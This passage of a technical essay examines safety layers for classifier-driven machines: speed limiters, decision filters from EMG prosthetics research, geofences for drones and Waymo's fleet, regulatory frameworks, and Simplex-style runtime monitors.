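which here is 0.67·T² for errors of up to 5 s. A 1 s error costs 67 cm where it used to cost 3 m, and the error has to last 3 s, up from 1.4 s, before the drone can reach the operator. A stop from full speed takes the same 5.2 m as before, delay included. The price is that the drone needs 5 s to reach full speed, where it used to need 1.7 s. For most flying that seems a good bargain, though it is a poor one for a drone that has to dodge something.

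openpilot's limits have been asymmetric too, at 2 m/s² for speeding up. But comma.ai could not simply leave braking uncapped, because openpilot sometimes brakes when there is no need, and a needless emergency stop on a motorway invites a crash from behind. Steering has no safer side at all, since a swerve to the left is no better in general than one to the right.

The pantry robot uses cameras to locate the person and limits the arm's motion towards them. The arm may move at full speed where its motion poses no risk. This works better than a fixed rule as long as the cameras locate the person correctly. MCAS could move the stabilizer nose-down because that is the safe direction for an aircraft about to stall. The same movement is dangerous if the aircraft is flying normally a few thousand feet above the sea and the sensor reads too high.

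## Filtering a classifier's decisions over time

A command limiter reduces how far a wrong command moves the machine, but the wrong command still reaches the motors. A decision filter between the classifier and the limiter is meant to stop it earlier. The filter rejects, delays or averages the classifier's outputs, so that only some of them become commands.

Most of the evidence about decision filters comes from prosthetic hands and assistive robots that people control with their muscles. Electrodes on the forearm pick up the muscles' electrical activity, a technique called electromyography, and a classifier assigns each short stretch of signal to a gesture. The systems described here do this 6 to 60 times a second, so even a low error rate produces frequent wrong outputs.

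### Confidence thresholds

For each input, a typical classifier gives every class a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. The largest is the classifier's confidence in its answer. A threshold filter accepts the answer if the confidence exceeds a set value and otherwise substitutes "no motion". Without such a filter, a classifier trained on five gestures assigns every twitch to one of the five.

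Raising the confidence threshold rejects more wrong decisions but also more right ones. *Effects of Confidence-Based Rejection on Usability and Error* (Robertson, 2019) examined how far the threshold can be raised before this stops being worthwhile. Twenty-four able-bodied people wore a cuff of eight electrodes and used four hand and wrist movements to steer a cursor to a target on a screen. Each person did 48 trials without a threshold, then 48 at each of seven thresholds from 0.50 to 0.80, with the thresholds in random order. Throughput, which combines speed and precision, was better at every threshold tested than with none, and best between 0.60 and 0.75. At 0.80, many participants found the control sluggish or could not start a movement.

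All participants did the trials without a threshold first, so practice may explain part of the improvement over that baseline. Practice can't easily explain the differences between thresholds, because their order was random. Errors kept falling as the threshold rose, but the rate at which the filter rejected correct decisions grew much faster. A designer who mainly wants to prevent unwanted motion might therefore accept a higher threshold than one who wants a device that responds quickly.

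These values are for the support vector machine that Robertson used, and they don't carry over to other classifiers. Earlier work with linear discriminant analysis, an older and simpler method, arrived at thresholds of 0.97 for able-bodied users and 0.90 for amputees, because that method is often very confident even when it is wrong. A threshold can't remove errors that a classifier makes with full confidence.

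### Votes and dwell times

A majority vote keeps the last few decisions and outputs the class that occurs most often among them. A dwell-time filter is stricter, accepting a class only after it has persisted without interruption for a set period. Both filters remove errors that are short compared with their windows, but they also delay correct commands.

Yang, Shibata and colleagues (2023), in *High-density Electromyography for Effective Gesture-based Control of Physically Assistive Mobile Manipulators*, combined a threshold with a vote. Thirteen able-bodied people used ten gestures to drive a Stretch, a light wheeled robot with an extending arm and a gripper. They had it feed them a cereal bar, pour cereal, pull off a blanket and screw in a light bulb. The classifier produced ten probabilities about six times a second, and the program then did the following:

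1. It averaged the new probabilities with its previous average, giving each half the weight.
2. If the largest average was above 0.5, it added that gesture to a list of the last three decisions. Otherwise it added "rest".
3. It output the gesture that filled at least two of the three places.

Suppose the average firmly favors "rest" and the classifier makes one wrong prediction with full confidence. The average for the wrong gesture rises from 0 to 0.5, which is not above the threshold, so the robot stays still. A second such prediction in a row raises it to 0.75, which puts the wrong gesture on the list once. The robot moves only after a third, when the wrong gesture fills two of the list's three places. This filtering delays the robot's response to a new gesture by at least half a second, which the team considered acceptable at the robot's moderate speed.

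One command had a much longer dwell time than the others. The user had to hold a pinch for three seconds to switch the gestures from driving the wheels and arm to moving the wrist and gripper, and a pause then prevented an immediate second switch. This seems sensible, because after a false switch even correctly recognised gestures move the wrong part of the robot.

The filter could not correct errors that recurred every time. Accuracy was 99.6% on the initial recordings and 95.6% when participants could see the classifier's output live. After about an hour, with the electrodes drying and shifting, it was 93.8%, and the classifier misread the pinch 20% of the time. The four slowest participants all complained of misread gestures. Recording new data for two and a half minutes and retraining for two minutes brought accuracy back to 98.8%.

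### Errors at a change of gesture

Many errors occur while the user is changing from one gesture to another, when the muscles may briefly produce the pattern of a third. Tallam Puranam Raghu, MacIsaac and Scheme (2023) studied this in *Decision-change Informed Rejection Improves Robustness in Pattern Recognition-based Myoelectric Control*. They recorded 43 people making all 42 changes between seven classes and ran ten filters on the recordings, eight established and two new. Majority voting made the output flicker less but did not noticeably reduce the appearance of third gestures during a change.

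Their better filter is a confidence threshold that jumps whenever the classifier's decision changes and then relaxes:

threshold = 0.4 + 0.589·e^(−n/30)

Here n is the number of decisions since the last change, at one decision every 16 ms. Immediately after a change, the confidence must exceed 0.989. This threshold falls to about 0.61 after half a second and 0.47 after a full second. An output that keeps changing therefore needs very high confidence to move anything, while a steady gesture passes easily. When paired with a recurrent neural network, which takes earlier signals into account, this filter let through fewer third gestures than all but one of the other combinations. It also slightly slowed the response.

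The participants in this experiment followed prompts and did not control a device. The filters ran on the recordings afterwards, so the participants could not react to a wrong output as a user would. The experiment did not test whether the filter makes a real prosthesis easier to use.

A velocity ramp accepts a new class at once but makes the machine move slowly at first, so a brief error causes only a small movement. In an early test, described in *A Decision-Based Velocity Ramp for Minimizing the Effect of Misclassifications*, Simon, Hargrove and Kuiken (2011) had amputees and non-amputees stack one-inch cubes with a prosthesis for three minutes. With the ramp, non-amputees stacked 76% more cubes and amputees 89% more. The ramp also outperformed majority voting, and 83% of the participants preferred having it. One plausible reason is that the hand starts moving immediately, whereas a majority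 vote delays it.

The 2023 robot also had a ramp. Its speed increased with the number of consecutive identical decisions raised to the power 1.5, and reached its maximum after 50 decisions, or about 8 seconds. A joint moved at 3% of its top speed after five decisions and at 35% after 25. The gripper moved in constant steps instead, because pilot tests had favoured them, so the ramp did not slow a false "open" command that might make the robot drop what it was holding.

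This ramp resembles the limiter's cap on acceleration, but depends on the classifier's decisions as well as speed. If the output flickers between "forward" and "left", each change restarts the ramp.

### A muscle-controlled robot at home

In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia*, Yang, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) took a newer Stretch into the home of a 39-year-old man with a spinal cord injury. He had no clinically detectable hand function, but a sleeve with 128 electrodes on each arm picked up the weak signals his forearms still produced when he tried to move his hands. Over twelve days he used the robot for tasks such as drinking from a cup, wiping his face and fetching a can from the kitchen.

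The filter resembled the earlier one but was stricter. It averaged the probabilities, relabelled anything below 0.75 as "rest", and issued a command only when six of the last eleven predictions agreed. This took 240 to 440 ms, depending on how consistent the predictions were. In the second week, with the classifier running live, the team cued gestures and counted false positives, which could trigger unintended motion. Averaging and voting together cut false positives from 4.2% to 0.1% for the left hand and from 8.3% to 0.5% for the right.

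These reductions are large, but they would be much larger if the errors were independent. Suppose each left-hand prediction independently had a 4.2% chance of being wrong, and every error fell in the same class. The chance of six or more errors among eleven predictions would be about 0.0002%. Voting alone left 0.3%, more than a thousand times as much. The rate varied from day to day, but even a day with 10% false positives would give only about 0.03%. The most likely explanation is that the errors came in runs, although some of the remaining errors may have occurred because the vote lagged behind the cues.

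Errors are likely to come in runs. The program classified 80 ms of signal every 40 ms, so consecutive predictions shared half their data. In Robertson's experiment, with 160 ms of signal every 16 ms, they shared 90%. A burst of noise will therefore often spoil several predictions in a row. A sleeve that slips spoils them until someone adjusts it or retrains the classifier, and the team retrained a median of twice a day.

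During the study, the robot's arm and wrist touched the man's torso. Yang and colleagues call this a teleoperation error and report no injury. They do not say whether the classifier made an error or the man misjudged the distance. The filter might not have prevented the contact in either case, since it passes any command that persists for half a second. A laser scanner slowed the robot's base near obstacles, but no such check covered the arm. The robot's low weight and the current limits on its motors, which stop a joint when it meets too much resistance, kept the risk from such contacts low.

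### Five identical decisions in a row

The running example shows how much the filter's effectiveness depends on whether errors come in runs. The drone's classifier makes ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour, and 2% of them are wrong. The filter passes an order after five consecutive identical decisions. A pessimistic assumption is that every error falls in the same wrong class, such as "forward" when the pilot's hand is at rest.

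A run of at least five errors starts at a given decision when the previous decision was right and this one and the next four are wrong. If the errors are independent, the probability of this is 0.98 × 0.02⁵, or about 3.1 in a billion. At 36,000 decisions an hour, that gives 0.00011 false orders an hour, or about one every 9,000 hours of flight.

If an error persists to the next decision with probability 0.9 while the overall rate stays at 2%, there are still 720 wrong decisions an hour. One in ten of them is the last of its run, so they form 72 runs averaging ten decisions each. A run reaches a fifth decision with probability 0.9⁴, or 0.656, so about 47 false orders pass the filter every hour.

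| | Independent errors | Errors that persist with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions per hour | 720 | 720 |
| Separate runs of errors per hour | 706 | 72 |
| False orders that pass the filter | 1 in about 9,000 hours | 47 per hour |

The two classifiers have the same accuracy, so a test that reports only accuracy does not distinguish them. To find out what a filter will achieve, a developer has to record the classifier in continuous use and count how often it is wrong five times in a row. The assumed figure of 0.9 is not extreme. It makes the average run of errors last one second, and a relaxed hand that happens to look like "forward" can easily stay that way for longer. Errors that an attacker deliberately sustains also pass the filter.

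A longer filter doesn't help much. Reducing the 47 false commands to one an hour would require 42 identical decisions, which would delay every command by more than four seconds.

The errors that pass the filter also do the most damage. By the distance formula for the limiter, a false "forward" has to last 15 decisions to carry the drone from a hover 6 m away to the operator. About 16 runs an hour are that long. If the drone drops an order as soon as one decision disagrees with it, the filter removes the first 0.4 s of each error, and the number of errors that carry the drone to the operator falls to about 11 an hour. If the drone also needs five identical decisions to drop an order, the number stays at 16, because the filter delays the end of an error as much as its start. The filter reliably removes only runs of up to four decisions, which would have moved the drone less than half a metre.

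Lowering the speed cap works better here. At 1 m/s, a false "forward" has to last 6 s for the machine to reach the operator, and an error that long happens about once in seven hours even without a filter. A filter is mainly useful against frequent short errors, which make a machine move jerkily and, as the last section showed, can add up to a drift.

### The delay for a correct command

The fifth decision comes 0.4 s after the first, so the rule delays every correct command by at least 0.4 s. If errors are independent, about one command in ten takes longer because a wrong decision among the five restarts the count.

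The added delay is tolerable for "forward" but may not be for "stop". The filter increases the drone's delay from 0.2 to 0.6 s. At 5 m/s, the drone travels 3.0 m during the delay and 4.2 m while braking, or 7.2 m in all. The operator signalling it to stop is 6 m away, so the filter, which the designer added for safety, would make the drone hit the operator.

The remedy is to require less evidence for "stop" than for "forward". If two identical decisions are enough to stop the drone, the delay is 0.3 s and it halts about 0.3 m short of the operator. This also lets through more false stops. If the errors fell in the "stop" class, there would be about 14 false stops an hour with independent errors and 65 with persistent ones. Most would only make the drone hover briefly, which would annoy the pilot but rarely be dangerous.

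A rule that counts identical decisions suits perception classifiers even less. A car's software may label a pedestrian "cyclist" in one frame and "unknown object" in the next, so the count never reaches five, even though the car should brake for every one of those labels. The software in the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 kept changing its label for her in this way. For braking, the filter should count decisions that require the same action, even if their labels differ.

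### What silence should mean

Often the classifier has nothing to classify, because the hand has left the camera's view or a lorry has driven in front of the officer. The designer has to decide what happens to the last command in these cases.

A drone following a pilot's "forward" gesture should stop when it loses sight of the hand, because the pilot may have dropped it when something went wrong. Programs commonly do this by letting the commanded speed decay to zero while no gesture is visible. If the drone slows at its braking limit of 3 m/s², it loses 0.3 m/s when the hand disappears for one decision, which the pilot will barely notice. If the hand stays out of sight, the drone stops from 5 m/s in 1.7 s and 4.2 m. Some programs instead multiply the speed by a fixed factor in each cycle, which gives an exponential decay. If the hardest braking, at the start, is also 3 m/s², the drone travels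 8.3 m, exactly twice as far, because it brakes more gently as it slows.

An officer's "stop" needs the opposite treatment, because it still applies when the officer is out of view. If a car stops for a raised hand and a lorry then hides the officer, the drivers whom the officer has waved through are relying on the car to stay stopped. If the car treated the officer's absence from the image as "no order", it would drive into their path.

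Both cases follow the same rule. A command that permits motion lapses unless the machine keeps detecting it, and a command that forbids motion stands until something explicitly cancels it. The rule favors the less harmful mistake, since a drone that drops "forward" too early or a car that holds "stop" too long loses a few seconds, while the reverse mistakes can injure someone.

To apply the rule, a car's software has to store the order with the junction it applies to, since an order attached to the detected officer disappears when the detection does. The software should also distinguish an officer who has left from one it cannot see. If the sensors have a clear view of where the officer stood and nobody is there, that is some evidence that the officer has gone, but a missing detection is no evidence if a lorry blocks the view. An officer's "go" should lapse when the officer disappears, but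 only while the car can still stop before the junction. A car already in the middle of the junction should usually drive on and clear the way.

A filter that holds an order also needs a release condition that occurs in practice. Tallam Puranam Raghu and colleagues tested a filter that locks onto the first gesture it recognises and unlocks when the muscles relax. Their participants went straight from one gesture to the next without relaxing, so the filter stayed locked on the old gesture, and the total error rate rose by more than 40%. A car waiting for a "go" from an officer who has left would be stuck in the same way, so it needs a fallback procedure after a while.

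The collision behind Waymo's recall over hand-directed traffic shows the risk. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, and a collision followed after something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo filed the recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. It had finished updating the software on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall.

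It is unclear from that account which order the officer had given. The officer may have been holding the car back, and it set off once it lost sight of the signal, or the officer may have waved it on, and it kept following an order that no longer applied. Making the car remember every order for longer would fix the first fault but worsen the second. Making it remember "stop" for longer and forget "go" sooner would address both.

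The same asymmetry helps with a question Hogan raises about the recall: what if the person waving the car through a red light isn't an officer? A false "stop" from a bystander delays the car, while a false "go" can put it in front of crossing traffic. The software should therefore require better evidence for "go", both about the gesture and who is making it.

### A stop that another judgement overrode

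Waymo's 2025 school-bus recall concerned cars that yielded to a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. US law generally requires drivers to wait during these signals because children may be crossing. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its software also had a feature for keeping out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. While a car was yielding to a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car to clear the way.

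The feature already existed, but the trouble began with a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software more often treated the car as being in the way. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus's stop arm had retracted. Police issued 12 citations for such incidents between 25 September and 14 November. Waymo reported no collisions and pointed out that the cars' systems for detecting and avoiding people kept working as they passed the buses.

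No filter on the classifier's output would have prevented this. Even fifty consecutive correct detections of a stopped school bus would have made no difference, because the software allowed the wrong kind of input to end the stop. Under the rule for orders that forbid motion, only the bus's own signals or a person with the authority to do so should have ended it. A prediction that the car might be in somebody's way is a reason to move in ordinary traffic, but it does not indicate whether children are still crossing.

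Under Waymo's remedy, getting out of the way no longer takes priority over waiting for the bus. The company installed it in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025.

The update may not have been enough. The Straits Times reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether it had failed, and most of the violations at issue happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place. One possible reason is that a stop can end in more than one way. The car in Austin in January 2026 stopped for a school bus, then drove on after a remote operator supplied wrong information. Changing the priority between two software features would not prevent that. A designer who wants a stop to hold would need to list everything and everyone that can release it and check each separately.

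## Geofences

A geofence is a boundary that the machine may not cross. The machine enforces it by comparing the boundary with its measured position, so the check doesn't depend on which gesture the classifier reports. A speed limiter slows the machine's response to a wrong command and a decision filter removes brief errors, but a false "forward" that lasts long enough will still take the drone out of the field.

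### How a drone's fence works

PX4 and ArduPilot, two widely used open-source autopilots, have geofences. The operator draws polygons or circles on a map before the flight and uploads them to the drone. Each shape marks an area the drone must stay inside or stay out of, and the operator can add a maximum height. PX4 also offers a cylinder around the take-off point, which needs only a radius and a height.

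During flight, the autopilot repeatedly checks whether the drone is inside the permitted area. If the area is a polygon, a standard test is to extend a straight line from the drone indefinitely in one direction and count how many times it crosses the boundary. The drone is inside if the count is odd.

A geofence usually takes the vehicle's position from the autopilot's own estimate, which combines satellite positioning with motion sensors, though PX4 can use the satellite receiver's position directly. Because the autopilot also steers by its estimate, an error in it can cause both the steering and the fence to fail. An attacker can cause such an error by sending false satellite signals.

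A simple geofence reacts only after the drone has crossed the boundary. PX4 therefore has an optional setting that predicts the drone's path and reacts early if the drone could not otherwise stop in time.

The operator also chooses how the autopilot responds to a breach. The options range from a warning to cutting the motors, with hovering, flying home and landing in between. A warning alone won't keep the drone inside the fence if the operator is slow to react. The other options switch the autopilot to a different flight mode, which takes control away from the gesture program. This only helps if the program can't switch its own mode back on, since otherwise the next false "forward" would take the drone over the boundary.

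### Safeguard

NASA's Safeguard puts the geofence in a separate device that works independently of the autopilot, with its own processor and its own means of finding its position. The engineers limited the device to a small set of functions so that they could verify each one, which would be impractical for a complete autopilot.

Safeguard predicts where the drone would come down if its motors stopped now. As that point nears the boundary, the device gives a warning so that the autopilot or pilot can turn back. If the drone keeps going, Safeguard cuts the power while the drone can still fall inside the permitted area. Cutting the power is a crude way to end a flight, but it works even if the autopilot has stopped responding.

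The separation reduces common-cause failures but does not eliminate them. Two satellite receivers on the same drone can both lose their signal beside a tall building, so the NASA design also allows for other sources of position.

### The margin inside the boundary

To stay within a boundary, the drone has to start braking some way inside it. The margin has to cover the error in the measured position and the stopping distance:

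margin = position error + v·t + v²/(2a)

Here t is the time the fence needs to detect the problem and respond. For the running example at its full 5 m/s, with a position error of 2 m and a response time of 0.5 s, the margin is

2 + 5 × 0.5 + 25/6 = 2 + 2.5 + 4.2 = 8.7 m

On a plot 30 m square, a fixed margin of 8.7 m on every side leaves a square only 12.6 m wide, less than a fifth of the area. At 1 m/s the margin shrinks to 2.7 m, so a fence that adjusts for speed can let a slow drone fly much closer to the boundary.

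The prediction must not assume that the drone's speed is constant. If a wrong "forward" arrives just as the fence reacts, a drone at 1 m/s can accelerate to 2.5 m/s in the half second before braking starts. It then needs 3.9 m to stop. A fence that only extrapolates the current speed would underestimate this distance by more than a metre, and wrong commands from the classifier could carry the drone that extra distance without exceeding the speed cap.

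Wind increases the required margin. A quadcopter brakes by leaning back, and a lean of about 17 degrees gives the 3 m/s² deceleration in the example. If the wind is blowing towards the boundary, the drone needs part of that lean to counter the wind, which leaves less for braking. A tailwind can also make the drone fly faster than intended if the autopilot controls only airspeed or only lean. An autopilot that controls ground speed compensates for the tailwind.

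| Case | Margin |
|---|---|
| Calm air, 5 m/s over the ground | 8.7 m |
| Wind uses up 1 m/s² of the braking | 10.8 m |
| 5 m/s through the air with a 3 m/s tailwind | 16.7 m |
| Both effects together | 22.0 m |
| Motors cut at a height of 50 m, calm air | 20.5 m |

If countering the wind takes all the drone's braking force, the drone can't stop, and no margin is wide enough. Pilots therefore also need a wind limit above which they don't fly.

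The last row of the table is for a device like Safeguard. Without air resistance, an object dropped from 50 m lands after about 3.2 s, and at 5 m/s it travels 16 m forwards in that time. Air resistance slows the forward motion in calm air, but a falling drone also drifts with the wind. The device must therefore act much earlier than a fence that relies on braking, so a drone with both will normally brake first.

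If the 2 m is the error that the receiver stays within 95% of the time, the drone will sometimes be more than 2 m from its measured position, and for seconds at a time. The fence's designer needs a limit that the error almost never exceeds, which may be several times the typical error.

### People outside the fence and people inside it

If the position error stays within its limit and the brakes work, the drone stays inside the boundary whatever the classifier does, even after a false "forward", a missed "stop" or a stale order. Unlike the speed limiter, the geofence doesn't rely on a person to intervene.

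A geofence protects people outside the boundary. The operator stands inside it, 6 m from the drone, so a false "forward" command can fly the drone into the operator without bringing it near the boundary.

An obvious remedy is a second fence, a circle around the operator that the drone must stay out of. At 5 m/s the circle needs a margin of 8.7 m, but only 6 m is available, so the fence would trigger before the flight began. At 1 m/s the margin is 2.7 m, which fits. If the drone locates the operator through a phone with a position error of, say, 2 m, the margin grows to 4.7 m, which still fits if the operator stands still. An operator walking towards the drone at 1.5 m/s covers another metre in the 0.8 s the drone takes to react and brake.

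The speed cap again makes the protection possible. A drone controlled by hand signals has to fly close enough for its camera to detect them, so its operator will usually be well inside the fence.

### What drone regulators require

Many aviation authorities, especially in Europe, assess the riskier drone flights with a method called SORA, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, published version 2.5 in 2024. The method divides the space around a flight into zones:

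- The flight geography is where the drone is supposed to fly.
- The contingency volume surrounds it and leaves room to bring a straying drone back. The flight geography and the contingency volume together form the operational volume.
- The ground risk buffer lies outside the operational volume and allows for a drone that crashes after leaving it. The simplest rule makes the buffer as wide as the drone is high, so a drone at 50 m needs 50 m.
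- The adjacent area lies beyond that. It extends as far as the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, but at least 5 km and at most 35 km.

In the running example, the 8.7 m margin is roughly the width of the contingency volume. Three minutes at 5 m/s is 900 m, so the 5 km minimum applies, and the operator has to consider who is within that distance.

SORA 2.5 sets the containment level at low, medium or high, depending on the drone's size, the operation's overall risk, and how many people are in the adjacent area, including any crowds close to the flight. The operator must be able to end the flight immediately if the drone leaves the operational volume.

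Under the stricter of the two containment levels in the older version 2.0, a drone had to average less than one exit from the operational volume per 10,000 flight hours, and no single failure could take it beyond the ground risk buffer. Developers also had to follow a recognised standard for any software in which a mistake could directly send the drone beyond that buffer.

A learned classifier could hardly meet those requirements alone. If it sends the drone towards the boundary once an hour, the fence may fail to stop it at most once in 10,000 attempts. If it does so only once in ten hours, the limit is once in 1,000. In either case, meeting the requirements depends mostly on the fence, which is a good argument for verifying the fence separately. The single-failure rule is also an argument against letting the fence share the autopilot's position estimate.

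In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates small commercial drones under Part 107, which requires the pilot or an observer to keep the drone in sight unless the FAA grants a waiver. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, which contains rules for routine flights beyond visual line of sight. Operators would hold a permit or certificate instead of seeking individual waivers, and the FAA would have to approve the area where they fly, including its boundaries. Flights would stay below 400 feet. The final rules may differ from the proposal.

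### The boundary of a driverless fleet

A driverless taxi fleet also has a geofence, though it can be as large as a region. Until November 2025, Waymo's California permit covered the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and an area mainly within the Los Angeles city limits. According to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then extended the permit to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California. Waymo chooses where within that area to offer rides.

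A car doesn't usually need to brake at this boundary, because its route-planning software leaves out the roads beyond it. The same method can exclude a type of road, such as freeways, or any street on a list. Freeways don't move, so the software can exclude them using a map and a position accurate enough to tell one road from another, without having to recognize anything.

Waymo began taking its robotaxis onto California's freeways in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's own account, describes 13 cases of its cars entering freeway work zones in spring 2026. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs marking a ramp in Phoenix as closed. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes, including improving its awareness of closures.

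On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into an active work zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving again. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Elliot Slade, who rode through roadworks in a Waymo car that month, described signs, lights and police in the distance and said the car "sped up".

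According to Waymo's filing, the May entries may have happened because the software failed to detect the work zone, because it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The second cause resembles the school-bus fault, where another consideration overrode a correct detection.

### The June remedy

Waymo decided on a recall on 8 June and began updating the software of 3,871 vehicles on 16 June. The update improved recognition of work zones and gave them more priority over other hazards. It also made cars slow down when the software detects that they may be in a work zone, and improved their response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned work zones better and to let remote staff give more help to cars that had entered one.

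The slowdown resembles the speed limits in the earlier sections, but it applies only after the software has detected that something may be wrong. A car that misses the cones and every other sign of roadworks keeps its speed. The operational changes don't have this weakness where they rely on advance notice of a closure, because the fleet can avoid a known work zone without recognising the cones.

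According to NHTSA, freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, and every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the update by 29 June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July, perhaps because passengers didn't get freeway trips immediately.

### Eleven more entries

The entries resumed in the autumn, or at least the count in Waymo's next recall starts then. Citing the documents for recall 26E086, Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. The recall appears to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles, including both the fifth and sixth generations of the driving system, whereas the June recall covered only the fifth.

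The entry counts don't show whether the June update helped. There were 13 entries in 38 days in the spring and 11 in 40 days in the autumn, but the fleet had grown, Waymo had expanded its California service in August, and freeway driving was restricted for part of the spring period. The two recalls' figures may also cover slightly different things, since the first recall concerns work zones and the second closed lanes. A fair comparison would need the number of closures the cars passed in each period, or at least the miles they drove on freeways. The update may have made each encounter safer, but it clearly didn't make the cars' recognition of closures reliable enough to keep them safe.

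On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any of the state's freeways, calling the repeated entries an "imminent hazard". The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* identifies the two incidents behind the decision. On 5 November, three cars drove into a work zone, which CBS News places on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The second incident was the I-280 traffic break the next day, when, according to Rivers, the car went briefly onto the shoulder.

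The DMV stressed that these incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrective actions. To get the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) describes Waymo's nationwide suspension as the second since the service began, though Waymo's filing also lists the April restriction.

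Waymo filed recall 26E086 on 19 November and was then still working on the software remedy, according to The Straits Times. In the meantime, a geofence keeps the cars off freeways.

The freeway ban holds even if the perception classifier misses every cone. It does not protect road workers on city streets, where the cars still operate, although a car at 25 mph has about a seventh of the kinetic energy of one at 67 mph. Engadget points out that losing the freeways could also considerably change passengers' routes, journey times and fares.

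### What the map doesn't contain

A geofence that excludes the freeways also excludes lanes that are open. It could instead exclude only the closed lanes, but the map would then have to include each closure before the car arrives, and some closures are known further in advance than others.

The Phoenix work zones in April were planned in advance, so in principle Waymo could have marked them on the map and its cars would have avoided them without having to detect the signs. This depends on accurate information reaching the fleet quickly. Suppose 12 of a company's cars use a ramp every hour and the map update arrives half an hour after the ramp closes. Six cars will reach the closed ramp before the update and must rely on their own perception to avoid it.

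Cones are harder to map because a crew may start late, close a different lane than planned, or move the cones during the night. The map would also need to be accurate to a single lane. A position error of 2 m makes no difference to a fence around a whole freeway, but it is more than half the width of a 3.6 m lane.

In a traffic break, the Highway Patrol slows traffic with its own vehicles, and the point that cars must not pass moves with them. A fixed map can't show that point. It correctly shows an open road, so the car must either detect the patrol vehicles ahead through perception or receive a message from the police.

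If a car has to locate the boundary with its sensors, its geofence is no longer independent of its classifier. A missed detection leaves the area unmarked, so even a planner that reliably stays out of marked areas may enter it.

Flooding causes the same difficulty. In an earlier recall, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as a temporary remedy, and NHTSA records that all affected vehicles had received these changes by 20 April 2026. But in May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News. A map can mark streets that often flood, and a weather limit can keep cars off the road when the forecast is bad, but neither can exclude streets that flood unexpectedly.

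### Geofences drawn during an emergency

One way to keep a map current is to let the people who close a road add the closure themselves. California adopted rules for this on 28 April 2026, before the cars' May entries. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that local emergency officials may send the operator of a driverless fleet an electronic directive closing an area for the duration of an incident. The operator then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave the area, and no others may enter. Some of the new rules took effect immediately and others over the following months, so some officials may not have been able to send directives right away.

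The directive supplies what the fixed map lacked, and a car can obey it without recognising a fire engine or a raised hand. But it depends on a radio link to the car, on the company's systems and on an official drawing the area correctly. The two minutes also cover only the time the company has to give the order. At 25 mph a car can drive 1.3 km in that time, and it must then still find a way out. This delay probably matters little for a large fire that lasts all afternoon, but it is too long when a patrol car has just started to slow the traffic, and the officer is unlikely to stop and draw a boundary first.

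The power might not help with roadworks either, because it belongs to emergency officials responding to a public safety problem, while road agencies and their contractors handle planned lane closures. A similar message from the construction crew could have kept Waymo's cars out of some of the work zones if someone had updated it whenever the crew moved the cones.

The same rules let the DMV impose restrictions on a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions, so it can tailor a restriction to a particular fault. For instance, a lower speed limit near roadworks would reduce the harm from a missed cone without removing the cars from the freeway. That limit would also depend on knowing where the roadworks are, which a ban on all freeways would not.

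Companies have good reason to obey geofencing directives, because a company that ignores one can have its permit restricted or suspended, which would take cars off the road. The rules also let police cite a company when its car commits a moving violation, but Phil Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted in *Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez, 2026), doubts that a fine of several hundred dollars means much to a large company.

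## Monitors that overrule the learned component

NASA's Safeguard cuts a drone's power before the drone can leave its permitted area. This is a simple case of runtime assurance, an architecture in which a trusted monitor overrules an untrusted component while the machine runs. Most designs are gentler and hand control to a backup controller that can brake, hover or steer away. The monitor can also guard against any danger the machine's sensors can measure, such as a nearby wall.

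### Simplex

The best-known design, the Simplex architecture, came from Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, who wanted to make software upgrades safer. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose researchers had found a way to improve yield and quality. The line manager refused to install it because the last change to the control software had stopped the whole process and cost thousands of dollars.

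The usual protection against computer failures, running three copies of a program and taking a majority vote, doesn't help here. If one copy gets the new software, the other two outvote it and the upgrade has no effect. If two copies get it and it contains a bug, their faulty output becomes the majority result.

Simplex lets the new controller run the machine while a simple, well-understood controller stands by. The two need not produce the same output, as long as the simple one meets the safety requirements. Sha and colleagues compare the simple controller to an airliner's oxygen masks, which work less well than a pressurised cabin but keep the passengers alive. They demonstrated Simplex with a personal computer balancing an inverted pendulum, a rod that topples unless it is constantly corrected, and invited the audience to rewrite the control program while it ran. According to their report,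 the audience could improve the control but not degrade it, whatever bugs they introduced.

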